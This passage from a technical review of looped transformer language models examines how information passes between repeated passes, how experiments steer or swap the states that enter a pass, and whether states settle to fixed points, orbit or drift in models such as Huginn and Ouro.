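input_i^(t+1) = embedding_i + h_(i−1)^(t)

Each token receives the previous pass's state from the token to its left rather than from the same token, so the first and second passes at a token can run at the same time. Every later pass attends to the first pass's keys and values across the whole text, but to its own only within a window of 64 tokens. This keeps the cache at about the size of a single pass's, but the model can no longer attend to most of the keys and values from the second and third passes.

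With two passes, the model scored 64.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 43.0% with one. With three passes it scored only 27.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the hand-over. They argue that receiving the neighbour's state harms performance about equally at every pass, while each additional pass helps less. The result is therefore evidence against extending this shortcut to a third pass, but it doesn't show that a third pass is harmful when each token keeps its own state.

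*Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* describes another compromise, a cache that holds one compressed vector for each past token, which every pass reads, and exact keys and values for only the most recent tokens. In TaH2, a design that *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) uses as a baseline, a token can read only the first-pass keys of earlier tokens, but it can also read its own keys from passes after the first, which gives it direct access to some of its own earlier states.

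### Later passes overwrite correct results

A model with only the latest state could still do well if each pass preserved the useful information. Liu tested this on very hard Sudoku puzzles, where one can decode the board after every update and check each cell. The test compared InfiLoop, which keeps a summary of past states, with TRM, a small puzzle network that carries forward only the latest state. Both ran for 72 updates of 26 layers each.

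After 36 updates, each model had correctly filled in 1.42 million of the initially empty cells. Over the next 36 updates, TRM changed 20.9% of these to a wrong value at least once, and InfiLoop changed 2.4%. Among the puzzles that both models had solved, TRM had lost 19.7% of the solutions 36 updates later, while InfiLoop had lost none. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by the end of the run.

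Extra passes can help a model even when they overwrite its earlier states. A second copy of TRM, trained with its developer's recipe, reached 83.7% at 24,960 layers, though InfiLoop reached 92.7%.

Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their machine-following task, and prevented it without changing the hand-over between passes. Models trained only on the answer at the last position after pass 32 got it right 100% of the time at that pass, 61% one pass later and 22% after 64 passes. Models trained instead on the answer at one randomly chosen position per example still got the last position right 99.8% of the time after 64 passes. With this training, an answer found at pass 5 may be checked only at pass 32, so the model learns to preserve it through the passes in between.

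The carry-last rule therefore allows overwriting but doesn't require it. What survives depends on training, which ordinarily rewards keeping results that help the final prediction but does little to reward keeping a record of how the model got there.

### A weighted summary of past states

InfiLoop changes the hand-over itself. Let z_t be the output of pass t. Under the carry-last rule, the next pass starts from h_t = z_t. In InfiLoop it starts from a weighted average of all outputs so far:

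h_t = N_t / D_t

N_t = βN_(t−1) + w_t z_t

D_t = βD_(t−1) + w_t

N is a vector and D is a single number. The weight w_t = exp(q · norm(z_t)) compares the normalised output with a learned vector q. At each pass, the decay β, a learned number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of every older output by the same factor. The model does not need to store the old outputs separately, because N and D contain everything needed for the average.

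The same rule can be written as a step from the old state towards the new output:

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t (z_t − h_(t−1)), where γ_t = w_t / (βD_(t−1) + w_t)

When γ_t = 1, this is the carry-last rule, and when γ_t is near 0, the model uses almost nothing from the latest pass. In the trained puzzle network, γ averaged about 0.40 while the model was still searching, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, and then settled at 0.56. The scoring vector received no labels for which boards were correct, yet outputs that decoded to a correct board had a median score of 7.25, compared with −0.58 for boards with 33 wrong cells.

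If all outputs had equal scores, the latest would make up 56% of the state, the one before it 25%, and the one from ten passes ago less than 0.02%. An output with a high score can remain influential for much longer. At the median scores above, the weight of a correct board would take nine or ten passes to fall to that of a new output with 33 errors. But the next pass receives only the blended vector, so it can't look up an individual output, such as the one from pass 5.

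More access to earlier outputs sometimes made results worse. When Liu fixed the decay during training, a version that favoured recent outputs solved 74.0% of the Sudoku puzzles, one that weighted all outputs equally solved 38.4%, and one that favoured the oldest outputs solved 2.0%. A version with a learned decay solved 82.1%. Most early outputs are wrong guesses, so keeping a full record of them interferes with the search.

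Several other designs are similar. *LoopMTP* (2026) lists "representation overwriting" among the faults of looped transformers and adds a learned way of combining states. *StateLoop* (2026) gives each token a second, persistent state. A gate controls how each pass's output enters this state, and the next pass takes its input from it. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) stores what each pass added and forms the new state from the original input plus a weighted sum of these additions. Older additions get smaller weights, but the original input always enters at full strength.

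### Attention across passes

A blend has the drawback that a pass can't choose what to take from it. Attention allows such a choice, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, extend it across passes. (They are not the Zhu and Wang who developed Ouro.)

Their variant MoLT-R keeps the usual hand-over of the latest state. In addition, each layer can attend to three sets of keys and values at once:

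- those of the same layer in the current pass, at the current token and all earlier ones, as in any transformer
- those of the lower layers in the current pass, at the current token
- those of every layer in the preceding pass, at the current token

A single set of attention weights covers all three, with q, k and v standing for query, key and value:

output = Σ exp(q·k/√d_h) v / Σ exp(q·k/√d_h)

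Here d_h is the width of one attention head. In a 12-layer model, the third layer of the second pass at the hundredth token attends over 100 + 2 + 12 = 114 entries. Because the preceding pass has already finished, even the first layer can read the keys and values of that pass's twelfth layer. An intermediate result therefore remains available for one more pass even if the end state doesn't retain it. MoLT-R gives direct access only to the preceding pass. Pass 4 can read the layers of pass 3, but it gets information from pass 2 only through pass 3.

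Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit as a reduction in prediction error (cross-entropy) in models of 113 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. The error was 3.318 with a single pass and 3.299 with a plain second pass. Adding access to the lower layers of the current pass reduced it to 3.293. Adding direct access to the preceding pass reduced it by a further 0.009, to 3.284, which is nearly half the reduction from the plain second pass. This direct access needed no new parameters and less than 0.2% more computation, though training steps took about 9% longer than with a plain second pass. These figures come from one random seed.

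At 700 million parameters, MoLT-R averaged 59.2% over ten benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for an ordinary one-pass transformer. Zhu and colleagues didn't include a plain looped model at that size, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from cross-pass attention and how much from looping.

Their other variant, MoLT-KV, removes the hand-over altogether. Each pass starts from the token's embedding and reads the previous pass's outputs only at earlier tokens. In the table for "Two plus five", the second pass at "five" would have no route to the first pass at "five". Even so, the error stayed close to the plain loop's 3.299, at 3.302 when every layer worked this way and 3.291 when every other layer did. Restoring direct access to the token's own preceding pass improved both figures by only about 0.005. For predicting the next word, at least in models this small, a token's own earlier pass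 seems to matter little as long as the model can still read the results at earlier tokens.

Giving up that access makes generation faster. Since no pass at a token depends on an earlier pass there, the model can run each new token through its layers once and still read the looped results of the tokens before it. Processing a 4,096-token prompt and then running 64 further steps took 1.01 seconds this way instead of 1.98, with almost no change in prediction error. Depth accumulates from token to token instead. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the model also reads the prompt one token at a time, the result at position t (counting from 0) equals that of a model that has made t + 2 or more passes. At position 100, a single run through the layers therefore gives the same result as 102 passes.

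### Carried channels and the route memory takes

Information can also survive from one pass to the next because the design copies part of the old state unchanged. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied a small version of Parcae, a looped model with the update rule

h_(t+1) = a ⊙ h_t + f(h_t, e)

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. Each number in a token's state is a channel, and a gives the fraction of each channel that the model carries over to the next pass. The block adds the rest, f. A channel with a = 0.99 loses 1% of its content per pass, so its memory, 1/(1 − a), is about 100 passes. At a = 0.3, the memory is about 1.4 passes. A later pass can get old information from the carry or from whatever the block copies forward, and Buehlmaier asked which of these a trained model would use.

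In the test, each sequence began with a symbol, followed by up to six filler tokens and a query. The model had to answer the query with the symbol. Each token could attend only to itself and the token before it, so the model had to move the symbol forward one position per pass without losing it.

The models relied on the block to keep information from earlier passes. They learned the task equally well with the carry fixed at 0.5, at 0.02 or at zero, and when the carry was free to change, it stayed close to its starting value of 0.5. When Buehlmaier cut the block off from the previous state and left only the carry, accuracy fell to about chance. But a trained model still depended on its carry. Setting the carry to zero after training reduced accuracy from 100% to 14% on the longest gap, perhaps only because the block's weights were adjusted to the usual scale of the state.

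The carry did matter when the number of passes varied at random during training. Models with a carry of 0.5 learned, while those with a carry of 0.02 or zero stayed at chance. Huginn's training also varies the number of passes, so this result is more relevant to Huginn, although Buehlmaier's trained models had at most 32 channels per token, against Huginn's 5,280. The relay is also an easy test of memory. The input re-enters at every pass and sends out a new copy of the symbol, so no position has to hold the symbol for longer than one pass.

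A carry that preserves early states for many passes also makes the loop converge slowly. In untrained networks with 32 channels, raising a single channel from 0.5 to 0.99 increased the number of passes the state took to settle from 168 to 1,535.

### The designs compared

In the table below, "one cache" means the keys and values of a single pass, and T is the number of passes.

| Design | What a later pass reaches at its own token | What it reaches at earlier tokens | Memory |
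|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Latest state | Keys and values of the same pass | T caches |
| Huginn, k entries | Latest state | During generation, the last k passes | k caches |
| Huginn, early stopping | Latest state | Where a token stopped early, its deepest entry | One cache entry per pass actually run |
| Huginn, warm start | Latest state; the first pass starts from the previous token's final state | Keys and values of the same pass | T caches |
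| LoopCoder-v2 | The left-hand neighbour's latest state, plus first-pass keys and values | First pass throughout; current pass within 64 tokens | About one cache |
| Hybrid Latent Attention | Latest state | A compressed vector per token; exact keys and values for recent tokens | One vector per token, plus a short window |
| InfiLoop | A weighted blend of all earlier outputs | No change to attention | One extra vector and one number per token |
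| MoLT-R | Latest state, plus every layer of the preceding pass | Keys and values of the same pass | T caches |
| MoLT-KV | Nothing from its own earlier passes | Outputs of the preceding pass | One cache when each new token runs once, otherwise T |

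## Does a pass use the state it receives, and can it tell which pass it is?

A pass can have access to an earlier state without that state affecting what it computes. Researchers test for an effect by changing the state that enters a pass, keeping the weights and prompt the same, and checking whether the result changes as predicted. The result does change as predicted in small networks and in Ouro. It is less clear whether a pass can also determine how many passes came before it, because Ouro and Huginn receive no pass number and would have to infer it from the state.

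### How much one pass gets done

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow arrows on a graph. Each prompt lists ten arrows, one leaving each of ten nodes, then names a start node and a number of hops, up to eight. The answer is the node at the end of the walk. The looped block has two layers and runs eight times in some networks and six in others. Training scored only the final answer, so it did not directly constrain the earlier passes.

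Applying the output head after every pass shows how far along the walk the network's prediction has moved. With eight hops and eight passes, five of twelve networks advanced one hop per pass. Two others still predicted the start node after the first pass, then advanced two hops per pass, reached the answer at pass 5 and stayed there. A network with only six passes was 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hops along the walk after passes 1 to 6. These are the most common predictions over thousands of prompts, so individual runs may vary more.

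Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built on Kleene's theorem) report in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that the number of positions a network solves per pass depends mostly on how many passes it gets in training. In their main task, the network reads a list of moves that each rearrange four objects, and at every position it must give the combined effect of all the moves so far. Networks that learned the task solved the list from left to right, at a constant number of positions per pass. They solved 0.51 positions per pass when training allowed two passes per move, 1.00 with one pass per move, 2.00 with one pass for every two moves, and 4.00 with one pass for every four moves.

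So these networks work about as slowly as training allows. One exception is parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd. There the pace never fell below one position per pass, because attention can combine several bits without extra computation. Zhang and colleagues also doubled the pace of trained networks that solved one position per pass by retraining them with fewer passes.

You therefore can't tell what a state contains from the pass number alone. After pass 3 of the same eight-hop walk, the state yields the third node in one network, the fourth node in another, and the fifth node in yet another.

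### Steering a frozen block

To test whether the entering state decides what a pass does, Wu and colleagues took a network that had made its six passes on an eight-hop prompt. They froze its weights and inserted a linear map J before one additional pass:

h_7 = F(J(h_6))

J multiplies each token's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It has 25,088 parameters and works on each token separately, so only the block can look up an arrow written elsewhere in the prompt. Wu and colleagues trained one map to make the extra pass predict the node one hop beyond the correct answer, and a second to make it predict the node two hops beyond.

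On new graphs, the extra pass moved one hop in 48.2% of cases without a map and in 99.6% with the first map. With the second map, it moved two hops in 98.2% of cases. The prompt asked for eight hops in all three conditions, and the weights and h_6 were the same, so the difference must come from the change in the entering state.

In a test that chained two maps, the map rarely found the answer by itself. When Wu and colleagues read out the answer straight after the second map, before the block ran, they got the right node in 0.7% of cases, compared with 78.9% after the block had run.

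The maps worked less well when Wu and colleagues applied them repeatedly, each time to the state from the previous steered pass. The table shows the percentage of correct nodes, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Map applied before each extra pass | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop map | 99.6 | 93.6 | 57.9 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Two-hop map | 98.0 | 68.1 | 23.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
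| Mixed sequences | 99.0 | 78.9 | 39.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

The order of the maps also mattered. A one-hop map followed by a two-hop map reached the right node in 65.3% of cases, compared with 74.5% for the reverse order. Training a map for repeated use extends its range but doesn't remove the limit. In a separate set of networks, maps trained up to pass 16 scored 97.4% on passes 9 to 16 but 35.1% on passes 17 to 32. A likely reason is that each steered pass produces a state slightly different from the block's or the map's states from training, and these differences build up.

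What a map can select also depends on what the block has learned. Three of the six-pass networks naturally moved two hops at a time. In these, the two-hop map still scored 85% to 98% when used twice, while the one-hop map scored 18% to 23%.

A controlled comparison suggests the same. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks from identical starting weights. They trained one network in each pair only on the final answer, and the other also on the correct node after each pass. With a map, the networks trained step by step succeeded at moving one hop in 100% of cases but two hops in only 13.2%. Those trained only on the final answer moved one hop in 66.5% of cases and two hops in 50.5%. So the state seems to determine which of the block's existing operations runs, though a more flexible map might reach others.

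### How the state directs attention

An attention head's attention weights determine which positions it reads from, and the values determine what information it reads there. Wu and colleagues copied one without the other between runs to see which carries the effect of the changed state.

In the Ouro experiment, ten shuffled sentences describe the graph in ordinary language as people passing a letter to one another, and the question asks who has the letter after a given number of steps. The researchers lightly fine-tuned the 2.6-billion-parameter model on questions of one to four steps, then froze it. They then trained a map on questions of one to eight steps and applied it before passes 2, 3 and 4. On eight-step questions, the model answered none of 256 correctly without the map and 251 with it.

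They then ran the model without the map but copied in the attention patterns of sixteen heads in pass 4 from the steered run on the same prompt. This gave 248 correct answers. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced its score from 251 to zero. Several control patches also scored zero: copying the values instead of the patterns, using patterns from pass 2 or from an unrelated graph, and using sixteen other heads. So in pass 4, the effect of steering depends on where these sixteen heads attend.

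By pass 4, the steered run had already made two passes with the map, so its patterns may have pointed to the sentence with the answer. The 248 correct answers therefore don't show that the unsteered run could follow eight steps once it had help.

Another test more clearly separates where the attention heads attend from what they read there. Wu and colleagues paired prompts that agreed on the first seven transfers from a given person but differed on the eighth. When they copied only the attention patterns from the first prompt's run to the second's, the model gave the name at that point in the second prompt in 182 of 256 cases. When they copied the heads' complete outputs, it gave the first prompt's answer in 240.

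In the small graph networks, attention patterns accounted for only part of the effect. Copying attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one raised one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% with the map itself. Copying patterns from a run with the two-hop map into one with the one-hop map raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. These are averages over three networks that Wu and colleagues chose because they naturally made both kinds of move.

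Attention also shifts between passes without any intervention. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) gave eight looped models prompts in which the answer comes before the question. In Ouro-1.4B's last layer, attention from the end of the prompt to the answer increased sixteenfold within two passes. Yet in all eight models the heads kept their roles across passes. A head can thus keep its role but attend to different positions in each pass, because its queries and keys come from a different state.

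### States from another run

If a pass uses whatever state it receives, it should work with one from a different run. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tested this with walks on a cycle of 16 nodes. Partway through a six-hop walk, they replaced the states at the end of the prompt and at the first digit of the answer with those from a second prompt, which had the same graph but a different start node. When they swapped the states after pass 2, at least 97% of the answers matched the second prompt's answer in three of five networks. A fourth network reached that level only when they swapped after pass 6, and the fifth, which had not learned the task well, never did.

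The copied state must have contained more than the current node, probably information about the rest of the walk or about the graph. When the second prompt had a different graph, a pass that read only the current node from the copied state would have continued from that node along the second prompt's arrows. One network did this in at most 19% of cases, and the other four in at most 6%.

Some networks can undo such a swap. In the rearrangement task, Zhang and colleagues replaced results the network had already worked out with results from another input. A network trained on the four-object version kept at least 97% of the foreign results. A network trained on a related problem with 60 possible arrangements recovered the right results for its own input in 99% of cases, presumably by working them out again, so its later passes may not need the earlier results. Most of the networks they tested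 stored a result once and relied on it from then on, which means their later passes do use what earlier passes worked out.

Olszowiec and colleagues used noise instead of foreign states, inserting it before the first pass. Noise four times the size of the entering state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times the size left Huginn largely unaffected. Ouro's state at that point contains the whole prompt, while Huginn's is random anyway. The result confirms that Huginn can do without its starting state, but it provides little evidence about whether pass 20 needs the state from pass 19.

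Together, the steering and swapping experiments show that the state entering a pass selects the next computation, but not that the model represents that state as the product of its own earlier computation. A state altered by a linear map, or taken from a different prompt, worked in much the same way as one the model had produced itself. Even the self-repairing network doesn't need to recognise a result as foreign, because it could repair the result by recomputing it from the input. Evidence of self-representation would have to show that the model treats its own earlier states differently from inserted ones, and none of these experiments tested for that.

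### Telling the block which pass it is

A designer can supply the pass number directly. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes how the original Universal Transformer did this by adding a pattern of sine waves to the state at every pass. The pattern encoded both the token's position and the pass number.

Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, use a similar code made of pairs of numbers. For each pair, they multiply the pass number by a fixed rate and take the sine and cosine of the result. The rate is 1 for the first pair, which gives (0.84, 0.54) for pass 1 and (0.91, −0.42) for pass 2. Later pairs have lower rates, so they change more slowly and distinguish passes that are further apart. A small network turns this code into factors that scale the inputs and outputs of the attention and feedforward layers, so the same weights can behave differently in each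 pass.

Xu and Sato argue for doing this using a memorisation problem. A network receives a number k and must return a stored value y_k by running one shared feedforward layer repeatedly. They construct such a network whose error is at most the largest gap between neighbouring values, which is 18 for the values 10, 12 and 30. If each pass t can also multiply the layer's output by its own factors η(t), they can make the error exactly zero.

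This doesn't prove that a loop needs to know the pass number. The first result is an upper limit on the error of one construction, and a better construction might not need the factors. The factors add parameters for each pass, which can hold some of the stored values. Xu and Sato also prove that a plain looped transformer can approximate any function in the broad class they study, given enough passes and numerical precision.

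In their experiments, the benefit varied greatly by task. On edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, accuracy at 100 passes on the longest strings rose from 47.7% to 88.3%. Sudoku accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 90.2% at 32 passes, and fell from 65.6% to 62.0% at 16 passes.

Several recent designs supply more than the pass number. *LoopMTP* appends the pass number, scaled by the total, and normalises the state separately for each pass. *LoopFormer* (2026) supplies the fraction of the computation completed so far and the size of the next step. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) supplies both the fraction completed and the total number of passes. The total distinguishes pass 1 of 2 from pass 2 of 4, which are both halfway through but which a model might use differently. The combined signal improved the model's predictions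 at every pass after the first.

Looping also works without a pass signal. Before adding one, Ladhak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model whose average score on ten benchmarks rose by 7.25 points between one pass and four. When Sesodia and colleagues removed the pass signal from their graph networks, three out of four still learned the task, compared with five out of five with it. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), accuracy on harder problems kept improving up to about 36 passes with or without a pass signal. If the state shows how far a task has progressed, the block can continue from there without a count.

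### Can Huginn or Ouro infer the pass number?

The first pass is easy to recognise in both models, because Ouro's receives raw word embeddings and Huginn's receives noise. After that, the block can get information about the pass number only from the state or from the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. If these stop changing after pass 10, passes 11 and 30 receive identical inputs, so the block cannot distinguish them. To keep a usable count, the block would need some part of the state to keep changing in a regular way, for example by drifting.

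No published study seems to have trained a probe to decode the pass number. The closest result comes from *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), in which the state of a small parity network went through a four-pass cycle. States four passes apart were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). An observer could therefore tell pass 5 from pass 6, but could hardly tell it from pass 9. The network also used the cycle to compute parity, so the cycle isn't evidence of a separate counter.

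Ouro's exit gate determines when the model stops, so one might expect it to track the pass number. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six passes, the gate signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the predicted token had settled. This delay is consistent with a gate that counts passes, but also with one that triggers only after the model's confidence has built up.

Models' behavior beyond their trained number of passes suggests that they don't stop by counting passes. In Ouro-1.4B, running two passes beyond the usual four reduced next-word accuracy on the prompt from 60.5% to 58.0%. The evidence is clearer in Wu and colleagues' step-by-step networks. When the prompt asked for eight hops, these networks had the right answer after eight passes, but all five moved on to the next node on a ninth. The networks trained only on the final answer stayed where they were, which they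 could do by detecting that the walk was complete.

The current pass number also wouldn't show how many passes Huginn has left, because the total varied at random in training. Ouro always made four passes in training, so its pass number would be enough to work out how many remain.

Even if a probe did recover the pass number, that would not show whether the block uses it. To find out, researchers would need to run an experiment like the steering test, changing only the part of the state that encodes the count and checking whether the block then behaves as it does at a different pass.

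## How does the state move from pass to pass?

In most of the looped language models that researchers have measured, the state changes a lot in the first few passes, then settles and barely changes. On a few tokens it circles instead, and in Ouro it keeps drifting. The weights and the prompt stay the same from pass to pass, so the state's path depends only on its starting point and the function that each pass applies.

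### A pass as a map

With the prompt fixed, each pass applies the same function, or map, h_(t+1) = F(h_t). A fixed point is a state h* that F leaves unchanged, so F(h*) = h*. In the earlier rule that moves x halfway towards 6, the fixed point is 6, and each pass multiplies the difference x − 6 by 0.5. With a multiplier of −0.5, x would also approach 6 but land on alternate sides of it. With a multiplier of 1, x would stay the same distance from 6, and with 1.1 it would move further away.

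A real state consists of thousands of numbers, and each can affect all the others. A table of multipliers, the Jacobian matrix J, therefore replaces the single multiplier. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the next state changes with the j-th number of the current one. Close to the fixed point, the displacement δ_t = h_t − h* follows the rule

δ_(t+1) ≈ J δ_t

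Suppose the state has only two numbers, the fixed point is (3, 1), and each pass turns a displacement (a, b) into (−0.9b, 0.9a). Starting from (4, 1), the state moves like this:

| Pass | State | Displacement | Distance from fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (3, 1.9) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (2.19, 1) | (−0.81, 0) | 0.81 |
| 3 | (3, 0.271) | (0, −0.729) | 0.729 |
| 4 | (3.656, 1) | (0.656, 0) | 0.656 |

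Each pass turns the displacement by a quarter-circle and shortens it by 10%, so the state spirals in towards (3, 1). If the factor were 1 instead of 0.9, the state would cycle through the same four points forever. If it were 1.1, the state would spiral outwards.

The eigenvalues of J summarise this behaviour. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which J stretches or shrinks displacements along one direction. A rotation leaves no direction in its plane unchanged, so it appears as a pair of complex eigenvalues, r(cos ω ± i sin ω), where r is the shrinking factor and ω is the angle turned per pass. In the example they are ±0.9i. In the complex plane, r is the distance from zero. If all eigenvalues lie inside the circle of radius 1 around zero, every small displacement eventually shrinks towards zero.

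The largest of these distances is the spectral radius, which determines how fast the state settles in the long run. At a radius of 0.5, a displacement shrinks to 1% of its original size in seven passes, and at 0.9 it takes 44. A displacement can grow before it shrinks. In untrained networks with a carry of 0.3, Buehlmaier measured an average spectral radius of 0.84, but a single pass could still enlarge a displacement in the worst direction to 1.88 times its size.

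The Jacobian describes the motion only near the fixed point. Further away, the layers' nonlinear steps matter, and normalisation limits how large their contributions can get. A state that spirals away from an unstable fixed point can therefore end up circling it at a limited distance, which is one way an orbit can arise.

### Huginn's tokens

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate end point, and measured each earlier state's distance from it. They also plotted the paths of individual tokens along the six directions in which the states varied most.

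The states of many tokens settled, but at very different speeds. Tokens in the key part of a question and at the start of the model's reply settled especially slowly. Even the three dots of an ellipsis behaved differently from one another, although they are identical tokens. Training used the same number of passes for every token in a text, so it did not set a separate pace for each token.

At other tokens, the state never settled. In a question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claire makes a 3 egg omelette, and the state at "3" quickly started circling in all six plotted directions. Geiping and colleagues often saw such orbits at words like "makes" and "thinks" too. In another prompt, the state at "wrong" drifted in a single direction, a motion they call a "slider". The same patterns appeared whatever random state the passes started from.

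"Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning" suggests that orbits could play a role similar to the periodic patterns that ordinary transformers sometimes develop when trained on arithmetic, and that a drift could count the passes. It tests neither idea. The state also orbits on the words "makes" and "thinks", so any such role isn't confined to numbers. A drift could count only a limited number of passes, because Huginn's normalisation keeps the state from moving in a straight line indefinitely.

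Orbits and drifts were also rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified the motion at every token of the GSM8K test questions over 128 passes. They counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its end-of-pass states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. They checked the remaining tokens for a regular oscillation (an orbit), then for a steady trend (a drift).

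| Text before the question | Tokens that didn't settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about maths | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of the assistant's character | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding tokens of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues made their orbit plots using the long character description, the setting in which orbits are most common. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since padding of the same length produced fewer unsettled tokens.

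The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at the plots. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a token whose state keeps circling within that angle of its last position counts as settled. The table therefore shows that large orbits are rare, but small ones may be more common.

Tokens don't settle in reading order either. Ma treated a Huginn token as settled once a pass changed its state by less than 2% of the state's length, and found that later tokens can settle before earlier ones. Buehlmaier's analysis of a similar design helps explain how a later token can settle while the keys and values it reads are still changing. No token reads the tokens after it, so the eigenvalues of the whole system are those of each token's own update, collected together. Each token therefore has its own rates of settling. A token that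 attends to a changing token will keep changing too, but the change it picks up may be below 2%.

### A fixed point for every layer

When the end-of-pass state has settled, the layers inside the block still change the state one after another. It just returns to the same place by the end of each pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that every layer then has its own fixed point. Suppose a block has four layers, B₁ to B₄, and X is a fixed point of the whole block:

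B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(X)))) = X

Now apply B₁ to both sides and write Y for B₁(X), the state after the first layer:

B₁(B₄(B₃(B₂(Y)))) = Y

So Y also comes back to itself after four layers, and the same reasoning applies to the states after the second and third layers. These states can be far apart. A settled Huginn token therefore goes through the same four states in every pass, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point. In an orbit, the end-of-pass state moves from one pass to the next and takes several passes to complete a circle. At the orbiting tokens they plotted, the state still cycled through the layers within each pass, but the whole cycle shifted from one pass to the next.

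They also prove that attention must settle along with the state. For a given layer, let S_t be the attention pattern in pass t and X_t the input to attention. Then

‖S_t − S_(t−1)‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖X_t − X_(t−1)‖

where B is an upper limit on the size of the inputs, κ measures the size of the combined query and key matrices, and d is the width of an attention head. The reason is easiest to see if the input is a single number x. Attention compares the input with itself, so its score has the form mx². Between two passes the score changes by m(x_t + x_(t−1))(x_t − x_(t−1)), which is at most 2Bm times the change in x. The step that turns scores into weights then at least halves this limit.

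The argument depends on weight tying. In an ordinary transformer, the next layer has different query and key matrices, so its attention can change abruptly even when the state barely changes. The bound also works in only one direction, so stable attention doesn't prove that the state has settled. The state can change without changing the attention scores.

### Three models settle and one drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran four trained models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems to see which ones reach a fixed point. After each pass, they measured how far every layer's state was from its state in the last pass. One of the models, the retrofitted Llama, began as an ordinary model with a billion parameters. Its developers turned its middle layers into a looped block and trained it further.

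| Model | Looped layers | Typical passes in training | Input enters at every pass | Normalises the state after each pass | Motion over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | No | Settles quickly |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 6 | 8 | Yes | No | Settles quickly |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 24 | 4 | No | Yes | Keeps drifting |

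Ouro was run for 128 passes, 32 times as many as in training. Each layer's attention patterns stayed very similar from pass to pass over the first eight passes and moved away from their trained form only later. The drift is therefore better evidence of what happens when Ouro runs for too long than of how it behaves in its normal four passes.

The difference between successive states in Ouro also falls to a low level, as it does in a model that settles. But shrinking steps can still add up to a large change. Steps of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to no more than 2, while steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually exceed any total. A rule that stops the model when two successive states are nearly the same can therefore stop it when further passes would still change the state substantially.

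Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose a stopping rule based on how the steps change from pass to pass. In their tests, it worked better than both Huginn's early-stopping rule and a rule based on step size alone. They studied models with several looped blocks in a row, each with its own weights. Passes within a block made small refinements to the state, which drifted further from one block to the next. That drift comes from a change of weights, unlike Ouro's drift or Huginn's sliders.

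During training, the steps within a block became smaller and closer to perpendicular. Pappone and colleagues conclude that the passes model fine detail instead of pushing the state in one direction. The spiral in the two-number example has the same two properties, since each step is 10% shorter than the last and perpendicular to it. Shrinking perpendicular steps could therefore come from a rotation around a fixed point, though in thousands of dimensions each step could also go in an entirely new direction.

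### Why some models settle

Ouro differs from the other three models in several ways, so Blayney and colleagues compared designs in small 12-layer networks with random weights. They tested several arrangements of normalisation, each with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five random seeds. No design was stable without injection, and most were stable with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation was unstable either way.

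In one unstable design, the state kept growing, so each new contribution from the layers was small by comparison and the state's direction hardly changed between passes. This made the state look as though it had settled. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't detect the growth.

Part of the effect of injection comes from the way old states carry over. Blayney and colleagues use a description from *Parcae* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, which splits a pass into a linear part and the rest:

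h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

A and B are matrices, and R contains everything the layers add. Without injection, A is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are all 1, so the linear part carries the old state over in full. Models like Huginn join the state and the input, then compress them with a learned matrix. The half of that matrix that acts on the state serves as A. Blayney and colleagues prove that with the usual random starting weights, the spectral radius of A is below 1 in very wide networks. After training, it was 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models.

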